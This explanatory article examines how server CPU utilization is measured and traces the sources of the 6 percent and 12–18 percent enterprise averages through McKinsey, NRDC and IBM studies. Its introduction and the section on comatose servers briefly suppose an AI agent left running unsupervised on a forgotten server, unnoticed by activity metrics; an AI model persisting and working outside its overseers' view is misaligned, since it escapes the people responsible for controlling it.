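# Low average server utilization in enterprise data centers, and whether it hides unattended work

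## What does it mean to say a server is 10 percent utilized?

A server is a computer that provides services to other computers over a network. It may answer web requests, hold a company's customer database or run the payroll overnight. Organizations keep their servers in data centers, which are rooms or buildings with the power and cooling the machines need. An enterprise data center belongs to an organization, such as a bank or a hospital, that runs it mainly for its own use and whose main business is not selling computing. Hyperscale operators, such as Google and Amazon, run very large fleets of similar servers.

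Some servers run a single operating system. Others are hosts, physical machines on which software called a hypervisor creates several virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and programs but shares the host's processors and memory with the others.

Since at least 2008, reports have put the average utilization of servers in enterprise data centers between 5 and 20 percent, with 6 percent and 12 to 18 percent the most familiar figures. If that is right, most company servers are nearly idle most of the time. Would anyone notice if one of them were also running a forgotten test job, a cryptocurrency miner or an AI agent that nobody supervises anymore? The answer depends partly on what the percentage measures, which is narrower than most readers assume.

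### Busy time divided by elapsed time

The figure nearly always refers to the central processing unit (CPU), the part of a server that carries out a program's instructions. CPU utilization is the share of time the processors were busy over a given period. A processor that ran programs for 6 seconds of a minute and was idle for the other 54 was 10 percent utilized in that minute.

A processor counts as busy whenever it is running anything other than the idle thread, a placeholder that the operating system runs when it has no work for the processor. The performance engineer Brendan Gregg (2017), in *CPU Utilization is Wrong*, therefore describes utilization as "non-idle time". In a sample reading from the Linux kernel documentation's *CPU load*, the machine spent 10.01 percent of its time on ordinary programs, 2.92 percent in the kernel (the core of the operating system), 5.44 percent waiting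 for disks and 81.63 percent idle. Adding the time for programs and the kernel gives a utilization of about 13 percent.

The kernel collects those numbers by sampling. At each tick of a timer, it checks what kind of task is running and adds one to the matching counter. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the result is usually close to accurate but can be badly wrong. A program that starts work just after each tick and goes to sleep just before the next would register as zero load, even though it kept the processor busy about 99 percent of the time. Gregg describes a different method, in which the kernel updates its count whenever a processor switches tasks, and this would not miss such a program.

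Servers with very different workloads can all have an accurate daily average of 10 percent. One might handle requests steadily, using a tenth of its processor time every minute. Another might run at full capacity for 2.4 hours each night and do nothing for the rest of the day. A third might have ten processor cores (the separate processing units on a chip), with one program occupying one core around the clock while the other nine sit idle. Only readings taken at shorter intervals, or for each core, would distinguish them.

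### Why percent busy is not percent of possible work

A server at 10 percent utilization usually could not do ten times as much work, mainly because of how processors share their parts.

Many server chips present each physical core to the operating system as two logical cores, a technique called simultaneous multithreading (Intel's version is Hyper-Threading). The two logical cores have separate registers but share calculation circuits. Chang (2024), in *Reassess CPU utilization on Simultaneous Multithreading Enabled Systems*, gives a simple case. Two logical cores on one physical core each serve three web requests in a second, and each request needs the whole physical core for a tenth of a second. Each logical core is busy for 0.3 seconds, so the operating system reports 30 percent utilization for each, but the physical core is busy for 0.6 seconds. An operator reading the 30 percent would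 expect room for 14 more requests, but there is room for only 4.

Chang was writing for Arm, whose server chips don't use multithreading, and the example is deliberately harsh. Chang's test with a real data-processing program gives a milder result. At 4 million transactions per second, the multithreaded system showed 13.9 percent utilization but was running at about 19 percent of its capacity. Utilization reached 95.3 percent at 20 million transactions per second, whereas scaling up proportionally from the 13.9 percent reading would predict a maximum of nearly 29 million.

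Clock speed also distorts utilization as a measure of work. A processor with only a few busy cores can run them faster, because the chip as a whole is producing less heat than it can shed. Long (2025), in *%CPU Utilization Is A Lie*, measured both effects together on a desktop processor with 24 logical cores, whose clock fell from 4.9 to 4.3 gigahertz as more cores became active. Long ran stress tests at different loads and compared the work done with the reported utilization. At a reported 50 percent, the machine was doing 60 to 65 percent of its maximum work on a general mix of tests, 65 to 85 percent on integer arithmetic and 80 to 100 percent on matrix arithmetic. In one of the matrix runs, twelve copies of the program brought reported utilization to 50 percent, and adding more copies raised it further without getting any more work done.

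Long tested one desktop chip and warns that others can behave very differently. But if work rises in proportion to reported utilization over the lower half of the scale, as Long's fitted lines roughly suggest, a server reported as 10 percent utilized would be doing 12 or 13 percent of its maximum on general work and at most 20 percent on matrix arithmetic, so it would still be mostly idle.

Gregg's criticism of the metric suggests that it can instead overstate how much capacity is in use. Processors are much faster than main memory, so a processor counted as busy spends much of its time stalled, waiting for data. In one ten-second measurement, Gregg found that a system completed 0.78 instructions per clock cycle, or 19.5 percent of the 4 its processors could complete. On a chip without multithreading, nothing else can use the stalled cycles, so it is reasonable to call them busy. With multithreading,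 a second program can use some of them, so the operating system may count some available capacity as used. A server's spare capacity therefore depends on what it is running and what someone wants to add.

### Memory, disks and networks

A server can also run out of resources other than processor time. Gregg's *The USE Method*, a checklist for diagnosing slow systems, defines utilization separately for each resource. Disk utilization is the percentage of time the disk was busy, and network utilization is traffic as a share of maximum bandwidth. Memory utilization is the share of space occupied, since memory does not have busy and idle moments as a processor does.

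These readings can differ widely. A database server may keep most of its memory full of records to answer quickly, while its processors are busy only 5 percent of the time. A new program that needed a lot of memory might not fit on that server. Measured fleets often do have fuller memory than their CPU readings would suggest. Similarly, a program that copies files all day could saturate the disks while barely raising the CPU figure. Uptime Institute's *IT sustainability* (2023), a set of answers to data center operators from an industry research and advisory group, recommends tracking at least CPU and memory over time.

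### Averages over time, over servers and over capacity

Published utilization figures are averages, often averages of averages, and each step removes information.

Averaging utilization over time hides short peaks. Gregg recalls a customer whose programs were slowing down because they lacked processor time, although the monitoring tools had never shown CPU utilization above 80 percent. The tools showed five-minute averages, but the processors were reaching 100 percent for seconds at a time. Data center management software commonly uses 15-minute or 60-minute averages, according to Uptime Institute, and the estimates in public debate often cover a year.

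Averaging over servers gives each machine one vote, whatever its size and however many programs it runs. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, has drawn attention to what this does to claims about virtualization, the practice of moving programs onto shared hosts. A company may truthfully report that it has virtualized nearly all its workloads and still own a great many lightly used machines. Take a company with 1,000 workloads. It runs 900 of them as virtual machines on 100 hosts, nine to a host, and those hosts average 40 percent utilization. The other 100 workloads each have a server to themselves, at 5 percent. The company owns 200 servers, and their average utilization is

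(100 × 40% + 100 × 5%) ÷ 200 = 22.5%.

The company has virtualized 90 percent of its workloads, yet half its servers are only 5 percent utilized, and average utilization across all servers is barely more than half the average for the virtualization hosts. The average workload, however, runs on a machine that is 36.5 percent utilized. If the company moved the remaining 100 workloads onto 12 more hosts of the same kind, it would need 112 servers instead of 200, and average utilization would rise to about 40 percent with no change in the amount of work.

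The per-server average treats all servers as equal, which they rarely are. An average weighted by capacity counts a large machine more than a small one. If each host in the example could do four times the work of a stand-alone server, the company would be using 33 percent of its total capacity, even though the per-server average would still be 22.5 percent. Uptime Institute estimates used capacity this way, matching a server's CPU utilization to its score on the Server Efficiency Rating Tool, a standard test of how much work each model can do.

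Writers on the subject sometimes confuse these quantities. Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are 'Comatose'*, explain the well-known 6 percent figure as the share of maximum computing output that servers deliver over a year. This figure describes work done, which a CPU reading can only approximate.

### The international standard

There is an agreed way to calculate the average. ISO/IEC (2017), the joint work of two international standards bodies, defines a measure with the unlovely name ITEUsv, for "IT Equipment Utilization for servers", in standard 30134-5. At a given moment *t*, the operator takes the CPU utilization of every running server, as its operating system reports it, and computes the plain average:

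ITEUsv(*t*) = (sum of the CPU utilization of all *N* running servers at time *t*) ÷ *N*.

For a server with several cores, the reading is the average over the cores. The operator repeats the measurement at equal intervals of one minute to one hour for a year, and the average of all the results is the ITEUsv. The operator must also record the highest value and when it occurred.

The word "running" matters because servers that the operator has switched off are not counted in *N*. Suppose a company owns 100 servers. For twelve hours a day, all of them run at 20 percent. For the other twelve, the company shuts down 80 and runs the remaining 20 at 50 percent. The standard measure is the average of 20 and 50, or 35 percent. But the servers were busy for only 25 percent of the hours in which they were switched on, and for 15 percent of the hours in which the company owned them. All three figures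 are correct, so readers need to know which definition a report uses.

ISO/IEC acknowledge other limits of the standard. They intend the measure for tracking improvement within one data center, not for comparing data centers, and they set no target. They do not combine servers, storage and network equipment into a single figure, because the units differ. The calculation leaves out servers for which no CPU monitoring tool exists, so a data center can have a respectable ITEUsv and still contain many servers that nobody measures. The standard also excludes servers that do most of their computing on accelerators, such as the machines with graphics processors that companies buy to run AI models. ISO/IEC confirmed the document in 2023 and published a one-page amendment, ISO/IEC (2025), in March 2025.

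European regulation also seems unlikely to produce comparable public figures soon. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) points out that the European Commission's April 2026 draft rating scheme for data centers does not address the efficiency of IT equipment at all.

### Lightly used and comatose servers

A server at 10 percent utilization is doing something, while a comatose (or "zombie") server is switched on but does no useful work, typically because a project ended and nobody turned the machine off. Articles about waste often mention the two together, and they are easy to confuse.

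Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, drew the line by activity over six months. Their data came from monitoring software that checked each server every five minutes, and they grouped the checks into 15-minute intervals. A standard server counted as active if at least 5 percent of its intervals showed network traffic, users, connections, or memory or CPU activity. Below 5 percent it was idle. It was comatose only if it had shown no activity of any of these kinds in six months or more. (They give the number of intervals as 5,760, which is sixty days' worth; six months would hold about 17,500. The 5 percent threshold is the same either way.)

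These categories count how often a server did anything, while CPU utilization measures how much processor time it used. A server with the steady trickle and one with the nightly 2.4-hour job both average 10 percent utilization, and both are classed as active, although the first is active in all of its intervals and the second in a tenth of them. A server that runs only a 15-minute backup each night is active in about 1 percent of its intervals, so it is classed as idle, but somebody may depend on that backup. This is why CPU and memory readings are not enough to establish that a server is comatose, as Koomey and Taylor argued in their earlier paper. The operator also has to check what traffic reaches the machine and who logs in to it.

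Comatose servers pull the average down. In the 2017 study, about a quarter of physical servers were comatose at companies that had taken no action against them. If a quarter of a fleet is at zero utilization, the remaining servers need to average only 13.3 percent for the fleet to average 10 percent. About 30 percent of the virtual machines in the later sample were also comatose, and a comatose virtual machine can go unnoticed on a host that other virtual machines keep busy.

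If an AI agent kept working on a server that everyone had forgotten, its network connections and processor use would make the server active by Koomey and Taylor's thresholds, even if nobody wanted the results. The activity readings would show that the machine was in use, but only someone who knew what the machine was for could tell whether that use had a purpose.

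## Where do the 6 percent and 12 to 18 percent figures come from?

The 6 percent figure comes from slides that McKinsey, the management consulting firm, presented in Orlando, Florida, in April 2008. McKinsey seems to have had readings from thousands of servers, though it published only a few examples. The 12 to 18 percent figure comes from a 2014 report by the Natural Resources Defense Council and Anthesis, a sustainability consultancy. They worked from interviews, earlier publications and their own assumptions.

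### McKinsey's 6 percent

James Kaplan, William Forrest and Noah Kindler wrote the slides, *Revolutionizing Data Center Efficiency*, for an Uptime Institute symposium. *Data Centers Are Becoming Big Polluters, Study Finds* (Lohr, 2008), a New York Times blog post, soon reported the 6 percent figure. It described a study mainly of corporate and government data centers, where servers ran at 6 percent of capacity on average and the facilities as a whole ran at 56 percent of peak performance. According to Lohr, McKinsey used data from the Uptime Institute.

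The Institute was therefore both host and source. GreenBiz's *Corporate execs must take charge green IT report says* (2008) credits the Institute and McKinsey jointly with releasing the report. When Institute staff told reporters in later years that utilization was low, they were not independently confirming McKinsey's result.

McKinsey was also proposing a new measure, Corporate Average Data Center Efficiency (CADE), in which server utilization plays a large part. *More IT efficiency metrics* (2008), a blogger's summary from the following week, gives the formula:

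CADE = (facility energy efficiency × facility utilization) × (IT energy efficiency × IT utilization).

McKinsey sorted the results into five tiers, the lowest running from 0 to 5 percent. Lohr's utilization figures, 56 percent for facilities and 6 percent for servers, multiply to 3.4 percent, so a data center with those averages would fall in the lowest tier no matter how efficient its cooling and machines were. The blogger admired the analysis of waste but pointed out that few people in the industry could agree on what a data center's "useful work" was.

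Later that year, Forrest, Kaplan and Kindler published some of the evidence in *Data centers* (2008). They analyzed nearly 500 servers at one media company. Almost a third had utilization below 3 percent, and nearly two thirds were below 10 percent. The company used none of the readily available tools for tracking utilization. They estimated that daily server utilization worldwide "generally tops out at 5 to 10 percent".

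The media company's average could have been 6 percent or much higher. Suppose the least busy third of its servers averaged 1.5 percent and the middle third 6.5 percent. The whole fleet would then average 6 percent if the busiest third averaged 10 percent, and 12.7 percent if the busiest third averaged 30 percent. The spread also affects whether an extra program would stand out, because one server may normally run at 2 percent and another at 15.

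The worldwide estimate is ambiguous too. "Tops out" could mean that a typical server's daily peak is 5 to 10 percent, so its average would be lower. Or it could mean that few companies have a daily average above that range.

A second example in the article covers far more machines and comes closer to the headline figure. A large company had 25,000 active servers running at an average of 5.6 percent of capacity. It planned to shut down more than 5,000 rarely used servers and virtualize some 3,700 applications. The company shelved a data center expansion and saved $305 million in capital costs. Even after these changes, it expected to run 20,000 active servers at an average of only 9.1 percent. Moving the same work from 25,000 machines to 20,000 would raise utilization only to 7 percent, so the projection must include something more, probably the growth in demand that the article mentions.

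Forrest and colleagues thank the Uptime Institute for "proprietary data and analysis". They do not say how many servers the data covered, how the Institute chose them, or how long the monitoring lasted. They also do not define utilization, so the 5.6 percent could be an average of CPU readings or some broader estimate of capacity.

### The 20,000 servers in the New York Times

Four years later, the New York Times reported a sample size in James Glanz's article "Power, Pollution, and the Internet" (September 23, 2012), which is also available as Truthout's *Data centers waste vast amounts of energy belying industry image*. Glanz wrote that McKinsey had analyzed energy use by data centers at the newspaper's request. McKinsey sampled about 20,000 servers in about 70 large data centers belonging to drug companies, military contractors, banks, media companies and government agencies. It found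 utilization of 6 to 12 percent, only slightly better than in 2008. Confidentiality agreements prevented McKinsey from naming the companies.

Within weeks, Wired published a different account in "Data Center Servers Suck — But Nobody Knows How Much", an article cited in Ohara (2012), *One way to tame those low utilization energy wasting server cpus*. In it, McKinsey spokesman Charles Barthold says the 2008 analysis, which produced the 6 percent figure, was the only systematic study of utilization the firm had done. The range of 6 to 12 percent was the firm's guess about the current rate, based on anecdotes from customers. Wired dated the data on 20,000 servers to 2008, and McKinsey declined to discuss the report in depth.

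Barthold's version is probably right. It comes from a named spokesman describing the firm's own work, and it explains why the 2012 result was a range, when an average over one sample would normally be a single number. If so, the 20,000 servers are the sample behind the original 6 percent, McKinsey measured nothing new for the Times, and citing the 2008 and 2012 figures as two studies with similar findings counts one study twice.

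Twenty thousand servers is still a large sample, about 290 per data center, but how McKinsey and the Uptime Institute obtained it matters more than its size. The servers probably belonged to their clients and members, organizations that were already paying for advice about data centers. This could bias the average in either direction, since a company may seek advice because its machines are idle or because its managers watch costs closely.

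Boing Boing (2012) carried a broader objection, that McKinsey could not have calculated a meaningful average for the industry because Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple would not have handed over their data, and figures from systems of such different kinds and sizes would not have been comparable anyway. The objection has force against Glanz's article, which opens with overheating servers at Facebook and covers data centers in general. It has much less force against the 2008 study if, as Lohr reported, that study covered corporate and government data centers, because an average for banks and drug companies does not require data from Google.

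Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher whom Glanz had quoted, made this distinction the main point of his reply, *The NYT article on Power, Pollution, and the Internet* (Koomey, 2012). He divided data centers into four kinds: public cloud providers, scientific computing centers, colocation facilities (which house servers that other companies own) and "in-house" data centers, his term for enterprise data centers. In-house facilities accounted for most of the industry's floor area and electricity use. Koomey argued that the low figures generally apply to in-house and colocation facilities. Cloud providers generally have much higher utilization because they have more users with more varied needs.

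Koomey also objected to Glanz's comparison with a scientific computing center at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Glanz reported had run at 96.4 percent utilization in July 2012. Scientific jobs can wait in a queue until a machine is free, but a company's servers have to respond in real time and need some slack. The laboratory's utilization is therefore a very poor guide to how busy a bank's servers could be.

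In *Giga Om on the NYT data center articles*, Koomey endorsed another writer's conclusion that the Times had made some mistakes but that its overall thesis was right. Koomey was more cautious about the trend, saying in the Wired article on MacSurfer that utilization is known to be low and has probably not changed in four years, then adding, "But we really don't have the data to show that."

### NRDC's 12 to 18 percent

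The 2014 report *Data Center Efficiency Assessment*, by NRDC and Anthesis, put average server utilization at 12 to 18 percent and stated that it had stayed there from 2006 to 2012. That range is two to three times McKinsey's figure for 2008, so the two claims are hard to reconcile. NRDC and Anthesis conducted more than 30 interviews and reviewed existing literature for the report, but they did not monitor any servers. NRDC's press release, *America’s Data Centers Consuming Massive and Growing Amounts of Electricity*, states more loosely that "much of the energy" goes to servers operating at 12 to 18 percent of capacity.

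Three references support the claim of a flat trend. The oldest is a 2010 InfoWorld article, apparently the one that *Has Virtualization Really Stalled?* (Lowe, January 2011) discusses. According to the passage Lowe quotes, research firms and vendors had found that most companies had tried virtualization but had hardly committed to it. If companies had stopped consolidating their servers, utilization might well have stayed flat. But this is an inference from how many companies had adopted virtualization, and it doesn't provide a utilization percentage.

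The next reference is a 2013 column on the technology site Gigaom. Yellow Bricks, a blog about virtualization, describes what seems to be the same column, in which a venture capitalist argued that server CPU utilization was still low and that Linux containers could solve the problem. Containers run many programs on one server with less overhead than virtual machines. McKinsey's figures were circulating widely by then, so the columnist may have been repeating them, though this is unconfirmed. Yellow Bricks was skeptical. A server's processors may be idle because it runs short of memory or storage speed first, or because somebody designed it that way.

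The remaining reference is to a 2012 report by NRDC itself and WSP, an environmental consultancy. They compared the estimated efficiency of five ways of running four applications that small and medium-sized organizations commonly use, including an on-premises server room and colocation. They found that a colocated server is only marginally better for carbon emissions than an ordinary server room if its utilization is low or its electricity is dirty. In a comparison like this, utilization is an input that analysts have to choose before they can estimate the emissions.

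To show that utilization stayed flat for six years, NRDC and Anthesis needed comparable readings from at least the beginning and end of the period. An article about virtualization, an investor's column and a model of carbon emissions are unlikely to contain such readings. Still, they did not simply copy McKinsey, because their range begins where McKinsey's 2012 range ends.

The report's appendix has a calculation that gives a result inside the range. NRDC and Anthesis divide servers into five groups and assign each group a share of all servers and an average utilization. Multiplying and adding gives

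The weighted average is (40% × 10%) + (30% × 20%) + (22% × 15%) + (7% × 40%) + (1% × 50%) = 4.0% + 6.0% + 3.3% + 2.8% + 0.5% = 16.6%.

NRDC and Anthesis assumed all five utilization figures, including the 40 percent for hyperscale operators, so the 16.6 percent result is not accurate to a decimal place. It depends almost entirely on the first three groups, which hold 92 percent of the servers and average 14.5 percent utilization. The same calculation would give 8.8 percent if those groups ran at McKinsey's 6 percent, and 21.7 percent if they all ran at 20 percent. The appendix records what NRDC and Anthesis believed about each group, but it can't be used to check whether they were right. IBM's measured average of 17.76 percent is a better check, and it falls inside their range.

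### How the figures changed in retelling

Writers who repeated these numbers often changed what they were percentages of. Lohr had written about capacity. Glanz wrote that data centers used only 6 to 12 percent of the electricity powering their servers "to perform computations", but later in the article defined utilization in the usual way, as the fraction of a computer's "brainpower" in use. Wired explained the 6 percent as a share of time. The electricity version then spread to other articles, such as Nautilus' *Facebook cools off*.

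Idle servers draw power, so electricity use is not proportional to processor time. Microsoft's *The Power of Incentives on Data Center Efficiency* puts the power draw of a lightly used server at about half its draw at full capacity. If a server is busy at full power 10 percent of the time and idle at half power for the rest, its busy periods account for 18 percent of its electricity, nearly twice its utilization.

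Other retellings treat the average as an upper limit. In their study of comatose servers, Koomey and Anthesis Group (2015) quote McKinsey as finding that utilization "rarely exceeds 6%". eWeek, reporting on that study, applied the phrase to individual servers. An average of 6 percent does not imply either claim, and McKinsey's own example contradicts the one about individual servers, since more than a third of the media company's servers were at 10 percent or above.

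NRDC's claim changed in a different way. IT Business Edge's *IT still struggling with server utilization* reported that up to 30 percent of servers were completely idle and that the rest averaged 12 to 18 percent. If 30 percent were idle, the average for all servers would be 8.4 to 12.6 percent. NRDC calculated 16.6 percent for all servers, so the retelling cuts its estimate by nearly a third and brings it close to McKinsey's 6 to 12 percent. A reader who saw only this version could easily conclude that NRDC had confirmed McKinsey's figure.

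Some changes were simple mistakes. Network Computing, a trade publication, gave the Times range as 6 to 8 percent. E Source (2012), in slides on small server rooms and closets, dated McKinsey's presentation to 2009.

Repetition also made the evidence look broader than it was. NREL (2014), a US government energy laboratory, included the 6 to 12 percent range in a guide to saving energy in data centers. Its source was an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page that cited the Times, which cited two estimates, one of them evidently McKinsey's. The Times, the EPA and NREL added no server measurements of their own.

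### Who had a use for low figures

Companies that sold ways to use servers more fully had a reason to repeat that most servers were idle, and they were doing so before McKinsey's presentation. In slides for a data center conference in London, IBM (2007) put the utilization of Windows and Unix servers at 3 to 30 percent and cited itself as the source. The slides promoted Project Big Green, IBM's program for more efficient data centers.

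VMware, which sells virtualization software, states that servers typically ran at 5 to 15 percent utilization when each had one application, and that many still run at only 20 to 25 percent. The first figure is an argument for virtualization, and the second for the further products and techniques VMware wants to develop, such as lending spare capacity to work that can wait.

Cloud companies interpreted the same figures differently. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argues that companies buy servers for peaks that rarely come, so their average utilization is often under 20 percent, while a cloud provider can smooth out peaks across many customers. AWS attributes a figure of 65 percent for cloud servers to NRDC's 2014 report, but NRDC and Anthesis used 40 percent for hyperscale operators in their appendix. Replacing that with 65 percent would raise their overall average from 16.6 to about 18.4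 percent, just above the top of their range.

Microsoft also sells cloud computing, and NRDC and Anthesis thanked Mark Aggar of Microsoft, among others, for help. In the Microsoft article on incentives, Aggar wrote that most servers work at less than 10 percent of their capacity. This could be compatible with an average of 16.6 percent, since a minority of busy servers can raise the average well above the typical server's utilization, but it is a more dramatic way to describe the same fleet.

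McKinsey sold advice on fixing low utilization, and NRDC campaigns for energy efficiency. The people with the best data had reasons not to publish it. According to the Wired article on MacSurfer, the largest operators treated their utilization as a competitive secret. David Cappuccio, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, suggested in the same article that enterprise staff would not want their bosses to know how poorly they were using such an expensive asset. The published figures therefore come disproportionately from people who gained by reporting waste, which is a reason to doubt the exact numbers. It is a weaker reason to think they are too low, because embarrassed managers would be most likely to hide the worst readings.

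### The case for taking the figures seriously

Despite these problems, several sources that do not all depend on McKinsey give figures of the same order of magnitude. Cappuccio told the Times that a recent Gartner survey of a large sample of data centers had found typical utilization of 7 to 12 percent. The article that Truthout reprinted also says that Viridity Software, a start-up, monitored a sample of 333 servers in 2010 at a data center near Atlanta belonging to the database company LexisNexis. Nearly three quarters of them used less than 10 percent of their computing capacity on average.

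Viridity's sample may overrepresent companies with idle servers. Viridity sold help with energy management, and companies that didn't already suspect they had idle servers would have been less likely to call it in. Before Viridity's engineers arrived at LexisNexis, a senior official there had already put red stickers on servers that seemed to be doing nothing.

This explanation does not fit Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. After Wired got in touch, Derek Moore, who managed Mozilla's data center operations, checked about 1,000 servers and found that CPU utilization averaged 6 percent. He was not embarrassed by the result or selling a way to raise utilization. Memory utilization was 80 percent and network 42 percent, and Moore explained that most of Mozilla's applications ran short of memory or storage before they ran short of processor time.

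An average utilization between 5 and 20 percent is much more plausible for enterprise servers in those years than 40 or 50 percent. The company with 25,000 servers at 5.6 percent is further evidence of a low average. For the higher figures to be right, Gartner, Viridity, Mozilla and McKinsey would all have had to miss the busy machines.

Choosing a number within that range is harder, because Mozilla's 6 percent came from one unusual organization, and the Gartner and McKinsey surveys became public without their data. The difference matters for capacity planning, since a fleet at 18 percent uses three times as much processor time as the same fleet at 6 percent. But at either figure, a typical server had plenty of processor time to spare for another program.

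The figures also describe a period that ended more than a decade ago. In 2012, Amy Spellmann of the Uptime Institute told Wired that companies using virtualization or cloud services had raised their CPU utilization to between 20 and 30 percent. So when the Times article appeared, a company that had consolidated its servers could already have been above NRDC's range and well above McKinsey's.

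## What have direct measurements of servers found?

Published averages of utilization measured on companies' own servers have usually fallen between 10 and 25 percent. The fullest study, from IBM, found that several thousand corporate servers averaged 17.76 percent from 2009 to 2011, which is close to the top of NRDC's range and about three times McKinsey's figure. Linux servers in the sample averaged 6.76 percent, while those running AIX, IBM's own operating system, averaged 21.05 percent. This difference may help explain how NRDC's and McKinsey's estimates could both seem right to the people who made them.

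### Early readings at HP and Google

In the early 2000s, people in the industry often put data center utilization at 20 to 30 percent. *Bounding the Resource Savings of Utility Computing Models* (Andrzejak, Arlitt and Rolia, 2002), an HP Labs study, compared that figure with readings from about 1,000 servers in six data centers on three continents. Monitoring software recorded each server's CPU utilization, averaged across its processors, every five minutes from September 2 to October 24, 2001.

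The published figures are percentiles rather than an average. In each data center, the server at the 80th percentile typically ran at 15 to 35 percent utilization over an hour, so four fifths of the servers were no busier than that. More detailed figures for one data center show that in any five-minute interval, half its servers were below 10 percent, the 80th percentile was usually between 20 and 30 percent, and about 5 percent of the servers were above 50 percent. An average anywhere from 5.5 to 26.5 percent would fit those figures. If the servers in each band averaged about the band's midpoint, the overall average would be about 17 percent.

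Andrzejak and colleagues found that 80 percent of the servers had utilization of at most about 30 percent. Most of those servers were probably well below that level, so the paper's phrase "in the 30% range" is easy to misread as a typical value. The pattern held for all eight weeks. But the researchers did not know how many servers each data center had in total, or what programs the servers ran, so their sample may not represent even those six data centers.

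*The Case for Energy-Proportional Computing*, by Google engineers Barroso and Hölzle (2007), plots the CPU utilization of more than 5,000 Google servers over six months. The servers spent most of their time between 10 and 50 percent utilization and were rarely completely idle or near their maximum.

Google is a hyperscale operator, so this is poor evidence about a bank or a hospital. Its large services spread data and requests over hundreds of machines, so each machine usually has a little work even when demand is low. A server that runs only a company's payroll program isn't kept busy this way. The chart also pools the readings from all the machines, so it would look much the same if every server moved between 10 and 50 percent during the day or if some servers always ran at 10 percent and others at 50. Barroso and Hölzle add that the shape varied considerably between services.

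### IBM's corporate servers

The IBM study, *Data Centers in the Wild* (Birke, Chen and Smirni, 2012), is a much better guide to enterprise servers. It covers several thousand randomly selected servers on five continents from June 2009 to May 2011. Banks, drug companies, retailers, consultancies and IT companies used the servers, which were in both in-house and outside data centers. Standard operating system tools took the readings, and the researchers calculated monthly averages from 15-minute values.

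The sample is limited in two ways. The researchers kept only servers with complete readings for the whole study period, so that additions and removals would not distort the trend. The two-year averages therefore omit servers that companies installed or retired in 2010. The sample also included only servers running Unix-like systems (AIX, HP-UX, Linux or Solaris), so the study does not cover Windows servers, which many companies used for email, shared files and internal applications.

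Average utilization was 17.76 percent for CPU, 77.93 percent for memory, 75.28 percent for disks and 45.17 percent for file systems. The CPU figure is a share of time, while the others are shares of space, so a disk at 75 percent was three quarters full but might have been nearly idle. The memory figure also makes the servers look fuller than they were. In May 2011, applications occupied only about 30 percent of total memory, while more than half held buffers and cached copies of data from disk. An operating system can usually discard cached data when a program needs the room, so many of these servers could probably have run another program with modest memory needs.

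Average CPU utilization varied a great deal between groups. HP-UX servers averaged 19.34 percent and Solaris servers 10.13 percent, between the Linux and AIX figures. Averages in five unnamed countries ranged from 7.25 to 24.91 percent, and the country with the most servers averaged 19.28 percent. A sample of only the Linux machines would have matched McKinsey's 6 percent almost exactly, while a sample of only the AIX machines would have averaged above NRDC's range. The operating system itself is unlikely to have caused these differences. AIX runs on IBM's own expensive hardware, and companies probably took more trouble to keep it busy.

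#### A few busy servers and many quiet ones

The average describes rather few individual servers. Birke and colleagues found that the servers' two-year averages roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which low values are the most common and higher ones become steadily rarer. With their fitted mean of 17.64 percent, the share of servers whose average utilization is above *x* percent is approximately

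share above *x* = e^(−*x* ÷ 17.64).

By this formula, about 43 percent of the servers averaged below 10 percent utilization, half averaged below 12.2 percent, and only 6 percent averaged above 50 percent. Nearly two thirds were below the mean. The researchers also looked separately at five enterprises with more than 100 servers each. Three of them followed an exponential curve, but the other two had much busier servers and needed a different curve.

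Monthly averages don't show how utilization changes within a day, so the researchers also examined readings taken every minute from May 1 to May 7, 2011. For each server and day, they calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how far the readings typically strayed from that day's average. The standard deviation averaged 8.75 percentage points, with 8.98 on weekdays and 8.16 at weekends. The values roughly follow an exponential distribution, which implies that half the servers varied by less than about 6 points and a minority by far more.

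To keep a stray minute from setting the daily peak, the researchers used each server's 95th percentile, the utilization it exceeded for only 5 percent of the day, or 72 minutes. More than 15 percent of servers had a 95th percentile above 80 percent, so they spent at least 72 minutes of the day above that level. The exponential formula would put only about 1 percent of servers above 80 percent on average over the two years, so most of the servers with these high peaks must have been much quieter the rest of the time. The median reading for the day was below 30 percent on about 80 percent of servers.

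Across the whole sample, utilization from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays was only about 1 percentage point higher than in other weekday hours and about 3 points higher than at weekends. Daily utilization followed a clear weekly pattern. Individual companies had larger differences between weekdays and weekends than the whole sample did, because combining servers with different schedules smooths the total.

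#### Misprints in the IBM study

Several numbers in the study cannot be right as printed. The most misleading one concerns logical partitions, or LPARs, the virtual machines on IBM's larger servers. The main table gives them a mean CPU utilization of 49.01 percent, a standard deviation of 20.10 points and a coefficient of variation of 0.85. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the mean should be

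20.10 ÷ 0.85 = 23.6 percent.

A later part of the study supports the lower number. It reports that average utilization for virtual servers was 19.4 percent at the start of the two years and 27.6 percent at the end, with a midpoint of 23.5 percent. The 49 percent figure is probably a typing error, so it is weak evidence that virtualization fills servers.

The shares of servers by daily minimum do not add up either. According to the text, about 37 percent of servers had a minimum below 1 percent and "another roughly 73 percent" had one between 1 and 10 percent, for a total of 110 percent. The researchers were describing a cumulative chart, so the 73 percent may be the total below 10 percent, which would leave 36 percent of servers with a minimum between 1 and 10 percent.

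The study gives the growth rate of CPU utilization as 0.22, which it defines as a proportional increase from one month to the next. These units are a problem because at 22 percent a month, utilization would grow about a hundredfold in two years. If the rate is instead 0.22 percentage points a month, utilization would rise about 5 points over the same period, which is near the 4 percent that the researchers report elsewhere.

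None of these errors affects the overall average of 17.76 percent, which is consistent with its standard deviation and coefficient of variation, and with the mean of the fitted curve.

### Did virtualization raise the average?

Virtualization should raise utilization, since one host can do the work of several lightly used servers. It is hard to tell how much it has, because most studies of virtualized data centers report on the virtual machines and include little data on the hosts. A virtual machine's CPU utilization is the share of time that its own virtual processors are busy, and it can be much lower than the host's. For example, if a host runs eight virtual machines, each with as many virtual processors as the host has real ones, and each is 5 percent utilized, the host is 40 percent utilized.

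In the IBM study, CPU utilization rose from 19.4 to 27.6 percent on virtual servers, but only from 10.9 to 12.9 percent on physical servers over the same two years. Birke and colleagues conclude that virtualization doubles CPU utilization, although they say some of the difference could be the overhead of running virtual machines.

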